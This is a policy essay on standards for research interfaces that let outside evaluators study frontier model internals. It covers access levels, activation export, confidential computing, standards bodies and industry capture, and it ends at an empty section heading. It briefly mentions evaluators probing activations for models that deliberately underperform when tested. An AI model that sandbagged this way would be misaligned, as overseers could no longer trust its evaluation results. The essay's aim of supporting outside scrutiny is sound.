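# Who Should Set the Standard for Research Interfaces to Frontier AI Models

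## What a research interface is and what a standard for it must settle

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train such models, and several of the leading ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models on their own servers. Customers use these models through an application programming interface (API), a set of software calls that lets their programs send text to a model and receive text back. The developer, the company that trains and controls the model, decides what else customers can see, and an ordinary commercial API usually shows them little more.

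Model internals are what lies between a model's input text and its output text. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on them using the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The numbers the model computes at each layer while processing a text are its activations. Gradients are also internal, and they give the direction and amount by which some score would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. The difference between weights and activations matters most for access, because someone with the weights has the model and can run it anywhere, while someone with the activations for a thousand prompts has a record of those thousand runs.

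A research interface exploits that difference. It is a controlled set of software calls through which outsiders study a model they do not hold. Its main users would be academic researchers and third-party evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test or study its model. Evaluators have been asking for such an interface with growing urgency. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in covertly misaligned behaviour, warned in May that without deeper access it may soon become hard to verify safety claims about loss of control. Apollo has an interest here because its work depends on access, but the view is widely held. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny. The direct evidence comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download.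 *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work on such models in which access to internals exposed harmful behaviour that prompting alone had missed. It also notes that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted full access of this sort on a closed model.

If several developers are to offer research interfaces, someone has to write down what the interfaces do. A standard is a document of common rules that a recognised body has approved by consensus. A specification is a technical description that anyone can issue and that is precise enough to program from. Either document would have to cover a lot, even for a single request.

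### One request, two developers

Suppose an evaluator suspects that some models deliberately underperform when tested. It has a method for training a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's activations for a pattern that would indicate this. The evaluator sends the same request to two imaginary companies, Developer A and Developer B, which both intend to cooperate. It asks for the activations at layer 40 for each of 1,000 prompts.

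"Layer 40" is ambiguous. A counts its layers from zero and B from one, and A's model has 60 layers while B's has 120, so layer 40 is at a different relative depth in each. "Activations" can also mean several things. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) distinguishes the outputs of individual neurons, the attention patterns that link one token to another, and the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. If A returns the residual stream and B returns neuron outputs, both have answered the question.

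Next, A feeds the prompts to its model unchanged, while B's system first adds a hidden block of standing instructions. Each token's activations depend on all the text before it, so B's addition changes every activation it returns. Sampling settings, which govern how the model picks each next token, matter only if the evaluator wants activations for the answers as well as the prompts. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures the choice is partly random, so both models' answers vary from run to run, and the activations for those answers vary too.

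Then there is the question of which model ran. A uses one fixed version for all 1,000 prompts. B is busy that afternoon and sends some of them to a quantized copy, which stores its weights as coarser numbers to save computing power. B does not mention this. Evaluators complain of exactly such things. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list among their practical obstacles:

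- providers that swap in quantized or weaker models when overloaded, without notice
- model updates in the middle of an evaluation, which invalidate the earlier results
- new reasoning settings that break assumptions which had been safe until then
- API bugs that surface only after hours of running, and servers that time out on very large, slow models
- "crushingly low" limits on how many requests an evaluator may send

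The list gives no counts and names no companies. Its authors, who include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, say they relied on their own experience where published sources were lacking. The list is therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often. They add that outsiders have few ways to check when a model has changed. This is a serious problem for the imaginary evaluator, because a probe fitted to one version of a model may give wrong readings on another.

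Extracting activations also slows the developer's serving software. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) explains why this happens with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The tool attaches hooks, small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. Serving software normally saves time by recording the sequence of operations needed to produce a token and replaying it with one instruction. A replay never runs the hooks, so the operator has to switch recording off. In the paper's timings, a run that took 0.445 seconds with recording took 1.567 seconds with hooks attached, about three and a half times as long. This slowdown gives developers a reason to cap the number of requests. The paper suggests switching recording off only for the layers under study, which would suit a request for a single layer,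 but nobody had built this when the paper was written.

The request does not specify which tokens to cover or how precise the numbers should be. Developer A sends the numbers for every token at 16 bits each, while developer B sends only those for the last token of each prompt, rounded to 8 bits. If the prompts average 200 tokens and the model uses 8,000 numbers per token at each layer, the full answer is 1.6 billion numbers, or 3.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Returning only the last token of each prompt reduces this to 16 megabytes at the same precision.

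B has a reason to send less, because the length of each list reveals the model's width, which Charnock and colleagues name as intellectual property that evaluators might extract. B could go further and withhold all activations. The evaluator would send B its probe, and B would run it alongside the model and return only the probe's outputs. Bucknall and Trager had already pointed out that it can be possible to train a probe without seeing the activations it is trained on. However, the evaluator could no longer check the raw data when an output seems odd.

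Finally, the standard must settle what the log records and how long it is kept. A developer worried about theft wants a full record of every session, while an evaluator worried about its test questions wants the developer to see as little as possible. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. A keeps the prompts indefinitely, and B deletes them after a month.

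The evaluator ends up with two files that it cannot compare, though neither developer refused it anything.

### Four separable jobs

Sorting these differences by the kind of decision each one needs gives four jobs for whoever writes the standard.

1. Shared vocabulary and access levels. Developers, evaluators and regulators need the same names for the parts of a model and for the depth of access on offer, so that "activations" or "grey-box access" means one thing in every contract.
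2. The calls and data formats. This covers how a program asks for a given layer, whether hidden instructions precede the prompt, which sampling settings apply, and how the numbers come back.
3. Security and limits on export. Someone must decide what may leave the developer's servers, in what quantity, who keeps the logs and who may read them.
4. Terms of service. These fix how long access lasts, how long a model version stays available, how many requests an evaluator may make, and how much notice it gets of a change.

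One group could finish any of these jobs while the others stayed open. The jobs also call for different people. An engineer who has built serving software can settle a number format in an afternoon but has no special standing to say whether an evaluator should get four weeks or eight. The jobs do overlap in places. The clearest case is that if exporting activations is banned, the calls must include a way to send a probe in.

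### The research API of 2023

Work on all four began before anyone framed it as standard-setting. In October 2023 Bucknall and Trager drew on 66 published papers and 12 interviews to assess what access safety researchers needed. Their sample included 25 papers on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's inner workings. Of these, 14 studied a model that the researchers' own organisation had built, nine used openly available models, two used a mixture, and none relied on a commercial API alone. Seven interviewees, all academics, said the lack of suitable access had decided which projects they pursued.

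Their remedy was a "research API", separate from the commercial one or built on the same machinery, with five additions for trusted users:

- information about which model the user is reaching, its size, its fine-tuning (later training on narrower material) and its training data
- the scores the model gives to each possible next token, and control over how it picks among them
- stable versions that stay available after newer models come out
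- the ability to fine-tune the model
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

The list does not include reading activations. The omission made sense at the time, since the interviewees thought interpretability methods were too immature for the largest models. They also disagreed about whether an API could ever support such work. One said that a researcher would need "everything", including full access to the code, while another thought that some of a model's structure could be mapped without anyone seeing the actual numbers. That disagreement persists in the design of the API calls. The request for stable versions seems to have made little progress, judging by the complaints that Brundage and colleagues compiled more than two years later.

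### Access levels AL1 to AL3

The most developed attempt at a vocabulary is the scale that Charnock and colleagues published in January 2026. They wanted to spell out what "appropriate" access means, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to provide it but doesn't define it. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time, and includes everything in the level below.

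- AL1, black-box access. The evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, including the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. It also gets earlier checkpoints, a version without safety training, and the ability to switch off safety filters. Information is minimal and the evaluation lasts at least 20 business days. The authors think this might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2, grey-box access. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model on its own data, change the sampling method, see the probabilities of output tokens and see how the safety filters responded. It receives a detailed account of the developer's own evaluation methods. This might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
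- AL3, white-box access. The evaluator can view and change activations, gradients and token scores, fine-tune the model towards any objective it can write down, and test the safety filters on their own. It sees full internal reports and has more than 20 business days. This might suit cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

The paper considers AL2 clearly within developers' reach today. It bases the levels on public information about current practice, and concedes that companies may give evaluators more or less access than is publicly known. The time allowed in practice, at least, was well short of even AL1, since the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

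The scale has a more basic problem as a vocabulary, which the imaginary request illustrates: a read-only look at one layer could be AL2 or AL3. The scale's general description of grey-box access includes observing neuron activations, but its itemised list for AL2 leaves them out. Other documents use the same or similar terms but group the types of access differently. The table compares the scale with the access categories in *Frontier AI Auditing* and in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a May 2026 report from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The RUSI report adopted the AL1 to AL3 labels.

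| What the evaluator gets | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | AL2 | Grey-box |
| A look at some activations | Grey-box in the general description, missing from the AL2 list | AL2 | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | AL2 | AL2 | A separate "outside-the-box" category |
| The weights themselves | Not listed at any level | AL3 | White-box |

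The most serious difference is in the last row. A developer that agrees to AL3 on the January list agrees to let evaluators work on internals through an interface while the weights stay on its servers, but on the May list AL3 commits it to opening up the weights. A company's lawyers would treat these as different commitments. The May document came out four months later and cites the January one as its source for the levels, so people can adopt the labels without checking which definitions apply. Whoever standardizes the vocabulary will have to specify what each level includes, item by item.

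### The Evaluation Instrumentation Interface

The Evaluation Instrumentation Interface is the closest thing to a design for the calls. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes it as a standardised layer that would expose useful internal signals to an evaluator without revealing the raw weights. The interface sits on top of confidential computing, which means running software in hardware that hides code and data from the machine's operator and can prove what ran. A controlled exit above the interface limits how much information leaves. The design therefore covers both the calls and the security. The paper sets out three arrangements that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more developers will accept one of them.

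The paper describes the confidential-computing layer as ready for production, but the instrumentation layer still "requires implementation and empirical validation". So a standards body has no working version to adopt, and a developer has no test to show that its interface conforms.

Parts of the idea have been tested. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, proposed a similar architecture covering activation capture, changes to internal representations, and gradients, then tried vllm-lens inside confidential hardware on GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, report that the protection added 33% to the running time with hooks attached, compared with about 7% in normal serving. Those percentages compare protected and unprotected runs of the same set-up, so they exclude the larger slowdown from switching off recording.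 The test shows that hooks and confidential hardware work together on a very large model, but not that a developer with a secret model would accept the arrangement.

A pilot with a closed model came closer to that. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described a "double-blind" evaluation, which hides the test prompts from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation institute AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute used the method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts. This partly settles the dispute over logs, since the developer cannot train on questions it never sees. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), citing earlier pilots that Trask and colleagues reported in 2024, identifies the main bottleneck as the time people spend on legal agreements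 and on reviewing each other's code, rather than the hardware.

That finding should have some influence on where people put effort, because a common document could supply standard contracts and pre-approved code. But it comes from pilots reported in 2024, before the first double-blind test of a closed frontier-class model. *Double Blind Evals* also says that evaluations of the largest models will need clusters of many protected machines, where hardware may become the bottleneck again.

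### The finding that no shared standard exists

As of May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found in the RUSI taskforce's report, there was no shared international standard or framework for giving third parties access to frontier models. Access decisions were ad hoc, security expectations were inconsistent, and the language varied between agreements.

The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the report draws on engagement with 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and civil society. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. This is a reasonable way to learn what practitioners know, but it is not a systematic search of what standards bodies have in progress. Google gave the project financial support, and the report carries the usual statement that its views are not necessarily Google's. Most of the report concerns the dangers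 of access, as a reader might expect when a developer provides money. It rates read access to internals as a high risk for model theft and accidental exposure, though it calls the ratings indicative, and it recommends session logging, credentials that expire automatically, and environments that block export. But it also argues throughout that evaluators need meaningful access, and its finding that no standard exists does not obviously favour Google.

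The finding also fits what others reported that year. Charnock and colleagues found no common framework for describing levels of access. Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluations almost always take place under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. The three sources are not fully independent, because the field is small and at least five *Frontier AI Auditing* authors are also among the taskforce's acknowledged contributors. Still, if a standard existed and none of these people knew of it, it would hardly be working as a shared standard.

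Candidates to fill the gap were already coming forward. In the same month, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offered the company's lessons on evaluation design in the hope of informing "emerging standards". The RUSI report itself names several forums where a standard could be developed, including the developers' Frontier Model Forum, the newly founded AI Evaluator Forum and its own taskforce, but does not specify which of them should write it.

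## How to test a body that offers to write the standard

The RUSI taskforce named several forums that could write an access standard but did not choose among them. Whoever chooses will have to compare very different bodies, such as a committee of national delegations, a government institute and a group of volunteer programmers. Every candidate will say it is open and expert, so it helps to ask questions whose answers an outsider can look up.

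*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) proposes three criteria for bodies that set frontier AI safety standards. Responsiveness means keeping pace with AI and revising standards when the field changes. Legitimacy means that a broad range of stakeholders takes part and that the relevant countries endorse the result. Expertise means having people who can write requirements specific enough for others to check compliance.

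Fort treats industry capture as a threat to legitimacy, but it deserves its own test because a body can have faultless voting rules while the companies supply every fact it votes on. A fifth test is also necessary because even a fair standard, written promptly by experts, achieves nothing if no developer implements it.

| Test | Questions an outsider can answer |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Who may vote? Who may appeal, and to whom? Can anyone read the drafts free of charge? |
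| Technical competence | Have the drafters built or run such an interface, and on how large a model? |
| Speed | How many months did the last comparable document take from proposal to publication, and how many more to its first revision? |
| Resistance to capture | Who pays? Who employs the drafters? Who supplies the information, and can anyone else check it? |
| Power to get developers to implement | Which developers have committed in writing? What does a developer lose by refusing? |

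### Fort's ratings

Fort applied the three criteria to three arrangements involving AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries began setting up in 2023 to test advanced models.

| Arrangement | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The broadly aligned countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
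| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| A globally inclusive forum, modelled on the ISO/IEC committee for AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The last row is the most relevant to research interfaces. Fort rates the inclusive forum low on two of the three criteria but still considers it the best place to set interface standards, because these standards let systems work together across borders, which requires many countries to take part and adopt them.

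That reasoning only partly applies to a research interface. A handful of companies would have to implement the interface, and if one of them doesn't take part, wide participation by countries without a frontier developer cannot make up for it. The interpretability example is also shaky, because Fort notes that the US standards agency NIST had listed interpretability among topics that needed more scientific groundwork before being standardized. An interface could still be standardized before that groundwork is done, because two laboratories can agree on how to request a layer's activations while disagreeing about what the activations mean.

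The ratings are one author's judgements about broad families of standards, and Fort gives no scoring procedure. They still illustrate why adding up scores would be a mistake, because a slow body may be acceptable for a vocabulary that changes little but useless for a data format that changes every year.

### Legitimacy: votes, appeals and drafts

Two official texts turn legitimacy into something checkable. In 2000 the World Trade Organization's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for bodies that develop international standards:

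- transparency, so that outsiders can see proposals and drafts in time to comment
- openness to interested bodies from all member countries
- impartiality and consensus, so that the process favours no particular supplier or country
- effectiveness and relevance to what regulators and markets need
- coherence with the work of other international bodies
- a development dimension, meaning help for developing countries to take part

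These principles matter because WTO members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate, and the treaty does not list the bodies whose standards count. A body that follows the principles has a good claim that its standards do. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee of the two best-known international standards organisations, describes its procedures as a way to safeguard the six principles in *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, call the principles arguably the WTO committee's most important decision in more than 20 years. They are WTO insiders, but they also examined 260 trade agreements to see how far negotiators had adopted the principles.

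The treaty's rule may not apply to research interfaces, because it covers products but not services, and access to a model on the developer's own servers looks more like a service. The principles are still useful as questions to ask about a standards body, even if the answers create no trade obligation.

The American text covers procedure in more detail. *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, known as Circular A-119, governs which standards US federal agencies use. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for those agencies. OMB (2016) announced the current version that January, replacing one from 1998. By default, agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, and a body that produces them must have five attributes.

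1. Openness. Interested parties get a meaningful chance to take part, without discrimination, and can see how the process works.
2. Balance. A broad range of parties is involved, with "no single interest dominating the decision-making".
3. Due process. The body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows enough time to review drafts, shows participants each other's objections and resolves conflicts fairly.
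4. Appeals. Someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
5. Consensus. This means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

Suppose a forum proposes to let developers return activations for only the last token of each prompt. An evaluator outside the forum should be able to read the draft before the vote, object, and see how others answered the objection. If the forum cut the notice period short, the evaluator could appeal. But the appeal that the Circular requires covers only procedure, so it would not help if the forum followed its rules and made a poor technical choice. Votes therefore matter more than appeals. The balance rule applies to evaluators as well, because a body they dominated might write generous access rules and neglect theft of the model.

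Cost can keep out people whom the rules allow to take part. OMB asks agencies to consider whether fees and ways of participating exclude small companies, public interest groups or the general public. It also asks whether the body lets people read the standard free online during the comment period. University researchers would struggle to pay for drafts or seats.

A body that lacks some of the five attributes can still be considered. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, the Circular allows agencies to use other standards or write their own. It also says that standards for terminology or measurement methods ordinarily need less scrutiny, if they are mainly empirical, than standards that involve less objective factors. By that reasoning, the number format for activations needs less procedural protection than the rules on how much an evaluator may export.

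There can also be legal consequences. AMTSO sets standards for testing anti-malware products, and Symantec, which sold such products, was one of its principal members. As Contreras (2019) recounts, a company called NSS brought an antitrust suit against both. They invoked a 2004 law that protects standards organisations from per se liability, under which a court condemns conduct without weighing its effects. The law defines those organisations by the same five attributes. In June 2019 the US Justice Department intervened, arguing that the court should not dismiss the claim because whether AMTSO qualified was an open question of fact. A forum where AI developers agree on how outsiders may test their models could face the same question.

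### Competence and speed

The best evidence of competence is working code. People who have attached hooks to a large model already know that recording must be off, that layer numbers need a counting convention, and that a model spread over many machines behaves differently from one on a single chip. An evaluator can look for a public code repository, ask which models the software has run on, and check whether its developers are also drafting the standard. A detailed design without a working version, such as the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, is only partial evidence of competence.

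A body's competence in one job is weak evidence of its competence in the others. Fort rates the inclusive forum low because most of its members are general standards organisations, which consult specialists at home instead of employing them. Such an organisation may still be good at defining terms. A group of programmers may write excellent calls but not know how a contract should divide liability for a leak.

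The time a body takes to first revise a standard matters as much as the time it takes to publish one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, notes that a standard with specific requirements needs revising as fast as the technology changes, while one that refers only to "best practices" can stay current but gives users and auditors little guidance. Brundage and colleagues also complain about standards that take years to update while AI changes within months. ISO normally takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard and typically waits five years before reviewing it, which would be too slow for a data format.

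Careful drafting can make a standard last longer. OMB prefers performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open. A rule that an evaluator must be able to obtain any named layer's activations to a stated precision would outlast several file formats. However, two developers could satisfy that rule and still return incompatible files, so someone would also have to maintain a shared format.

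A body's record of working quickly also needs scrutiny. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that if formal bodies stay slow, companies' de facto standards will continue to dominate. It cites the early internet, where open and iterative work on the TCP/IP protocols outpaced the more rigid OSI project. But it adds that quick results earn trust only if the design is transparent, people test it repeatedly, and regulators and markets visibly adopt it.

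The most detailed evidence on this trade-off comes from Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). They interviewed 50 experts, chosen to include people who write standards in formal bodies, people in rival institutions, and people in government and business who use what they produce. Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because newcomers reopened points that were close to agreement. Fast-track procedures, by contrast, leave less time for scrutiny and so make corporate capture easier.

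The study examined fairness in language models, and its authors do not present that case as representative of all AI standards. Choosing a number format does not involve the disputes about values that fairness does, so their doubts about settling moral questions in a technical committee matter little for the calls. Their findings about time and participation should apply better, because they concern how standards bodies work.

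### Would developers adopt it without pressure?

Roberts and Ziosi also distinguish standards by the problem they solve, which matters for the fifth test. Some standards let things connect. Ordinary trains can't run on a line that changes gauge, so railway builders have their own reasons to agree on one. Companies write standards of this kind with little prompting, because compatible products reach more customers. A related kind connects organisations. Standard contracts, for example, save each pair of parties from negotiating new terms.

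Other standards limit harm to third parties, such as pollution. A company pays to comply while outsiders get much of the benefit, so it usually complies only under pressure from regulators or customers, or to protect its reputation. Roberts and Ziosi classify most work on advanced AI standards so far as this kind, or as standards that reconcile different countries' rules.

A research interface consists largely of calls and formats, like a connection standard, but the incentives to adopt it are closer to those for a harm standard. Developer A's model does not need to work with Developer B's, and neither company loses a customer if their activation files differ. The evaluator gains from uniformity because it can write its software once and compare the results. The developers pay for the engineering, accept slower serving, risk exposing details of their models, and may receive findings that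 delay a release. Market demand alone may therefore never produce a common interface.

Terms of service are a partial exception, because both sides lose time when lawyers negotiate every evaluation from scratch, as they did in the early double-blind pilots. Developers might well adopt a standard contract for their own convenience while still resisting a common way to export activations.

This is an inference from who gains and who pays, and some developments would weaken it. Developers' own interpretability teams also need to read activations, and if they found shared tools cheaper than private ones, an external interface would cost little extra. A legal duty to provide access would also weaken the inference, because a developer that had to give many evaluators access would prefer to build one interface for all of them.

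Pressure from insurers or customers seems less promising. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers have good reason to support credible standards, but expects their clients to be mostly businesses that build on or deploy models, rather than the models' developers. Roberts and Ziosi add that buyers of general-purpose AI are spread across so many sectors that few can dictate terms to a supplier. The strongest evidence against the inference would be several competing developers adopting the same API calls for accessing model internals without a regulator asking them to. The Google DeepMind pilot shows that one developer will volunteer for a new kind of outside test, but it doesn't show that developers are converging.

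### The power to get developers to implement it

If developers need to be pushed to adopt the standard, the body that writes it must be able to push them or have a partner that can. Publishing a standard is a poor sign of success, because organisations may not adopt it. The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that few organisations adopt international AI standards, although some companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. The experts also described several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, as largely absent from formal standards work.

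A regulator can cite a standard in law. A government can require it when buying, and Circular A-119 tells US agencies to consider consensus standards first for both procurement and regulation. A certification scheme can reward compliance, though a certificate for a model that changes every few weeks may soon lose its value. A body with none of these powers has to rely on persuasion. The first safety institutes in the UK, the US and Japan were in this position, with no regulatory powers according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024).

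One test of a standards body is whom it can sanction. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit overseer for AI auditors, modelled on the US board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. The overseer could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. But a developer that refused to open a research interface would lose nothing directly, unless a law or a customer also required an audit by an accredited auditor.

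Developers' promises vary just as much in value. A company that says it supports a standard has committed to very little. A promise to offer specific calls on specific models by a set date is better, and a conformance test that an outsider runs on the live interface is better still.

### Four routes to capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 book on regulatory capture, say it occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). By this definition, a single concession is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that the industry had no part in. In ProMarket, Carpenter adds that capture ranges from weak to strong, and suggests judging the public interest by what the legislature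 intended when it passed the law.

A voluntary standard has no statute behind it, so the body should write down the standard's purpose before drafting begins. The purpose could be, for example, that an outside evaluator must be able to check a developer's claims about its model's internals. People can then compare every later exemption with that stated purpose.

An interface standard captured by industry would probably be weak, with optional calls, low request limits and a broad right to refuse. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. In the older theory of capture, large companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. That could also happen here if the standard required confidential hardware that only the largest developers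 could afford.

Voting is the most visible route to influence. Formal rules may give each country one vote, but Roberts and Ziosi heard that some large technology companies influence several votes by placing experts on several national committees. The sign of this is that supposedly separate delegations include people from the same employer, especially if those delegations take the same position against evaluators.

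Financial influence is harder to see. A developer may pay a large share of a body's budget, or fees may keep its critics from taking part. The published accounts should show whether the body could survive losing its largest funder. Funding alone is weak evidence of influence, and a stronger sign would be a topic that disappeared from the work plan after a funder objected to it.

Staffing matters because drafting takes time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Those with more time will tend to write the first draft, leaving everyone else to propose amendments. The document history shows who employs the editors and whose amendments survive. Government bodies are also exposed to industry influence. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the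 safety institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

Company influence is hardest to see when it comes through the information a body depends on. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack knowledge turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. Only a developer knows what an interface would cost to run on its servers or what its models' activations might reveal. The sign of this dependence is a restriction in the standard that rests on a claim nobody outside the company can check.

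*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information through comments alone. However, a company that makes uncited claims about its own servers would score low on a count of citations, and dependence on such claims is the kind that matters for a research interface. The study also leaves out lobbying and private meetings.

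None of these signs is proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers diagnose capture far too readily. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted it. An email from an AI company welcoming a friendly standards forum would be equally weak evidence.

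Developers' engineers can help write the standard without this amounting to capture. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly where regulators need technical knowledge. It is nearly indispensable for a research interface, because the interface's calls must work with the serving software that developers run. The important questions are whether others can test the engineers' claims and what the body then does with those claims.

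Suppose a developer says that exporting activations slows its servers too much. McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, from open-source software that anyone can run, make a large slowdown plausible. The body could sensibly respond with a rule that lets developers schedule large requests for quiet hours. But using the slowdown to justify letting developers refuse any request they considered burdensome would defeat the purpose of the interface. If the body kept choosing rules that did this after developers had pressed for them, it would be fair to say that developers had captured it.

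## ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the formal international route

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations whose members represent countries. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers almost everything else. Computing falls within both remits, so they share Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI. A formal international standard for research interfaces would most likely come from SC 42. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes AI standards, but Fort considers ISO and the IEC more promising. Critics call the ITU's procedures too lax, and several major US companies have dropped out.

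SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its participating members must vote and contribute to the work, while its observing members may attend and comment. ISO's website listed 31 participating and 16 observing countries in December 2020. Roberts and Ziosi later counted 45 and 25, and the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 and 26, along with more than 800 experts. About a third of the members are developing countries. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and the chair is also from the US.

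### Countries vote and companies do not

As ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) announced, a single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, replaced several overlapping sets of rules governing the committee on 5 October 2026. This edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) gives each participating country one vote in a joint committee and gives companies none. A company can ask a national body to appoint one of its employees as an expert. Experts write the drafts in working groups, officially in a personal capacity. The national body decides how the country votes, and the rules call for it to take account of all the relevant interests at home.

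Non-profit organisations can also join as liaisons if two-thirds of the participating members who vote agree. A category A liaison may propose projects, comment on drafts and appoint experts, but it must have members worldwide or across a broad region. A category C liaison may contribute only to a particular working group. An evaluator without members could therefore qualify only for category C, and only if it is a non-profit.

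ISO's list of SC 42 liaisons includes Consumers International, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. It does not include the Frontier Model Forum, METR or Apollo Research. A government's AI safety institute could take part through its country's national body, but Roberts and Ziosi found that these institutes appeared to have weak relations with formal standards bodies.

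### From proposal to published standard

ISO and the IEC do not set their own agenda, as Fort points out, so nothing happens until someone entitled to propose a project does so. Suppose the British national body proposes a standard for requesting a model's activations. The proposal would go through these stages:

| Stage | What goes forward | Who decides | Threshold | Fixed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
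| Proposal | A form, a named project leader, and a first draft or outline | Participating members | Two-thirds of those voting, and at least five of the countries in favour must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus | None |
| Committee | Committee draft | The chair, after all members have had a chance to comment | Consensus, normally without a vote | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
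| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies, including those outside SC 42 | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies | Same as for enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Corrected text | ISO and IEC central offices | None | Up to 6 weeks |

Since October, a new proposal must also fit the committee's business plan or explain why it doesn't. ISO (2026) told committees that a departure from the plan is no obstacle to approval. Finding the required experts from five countries could be harder than winning the vote, because few countries have people who have built an interface to a very large model. A committee can ask for an exemption if only a few countries have the knowledge.

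The working group would then settle the details that made Developer A's file incompatible with Developer B's, such as where to start counting layers and which tokens to cover. This stage has no fixed length and no ballot, so those who attend and draft the text have the most influence.

At the committee stage, the chair judges whether there is consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Suppose the draft lets developers return activations for only the last token of each prompt, and evaluators object throughout. The committee's leaders decide whether evaluators are an important part of the concerned interests. If so, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they may go ahead if they fail. The evaluators could then appeal only through a body with standing,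 most likely a sympathetic national body. The chair can also skip the committee stage when the working group agrees on its draft, and since October this has not required a committee decision.

### The ballot arithmetic

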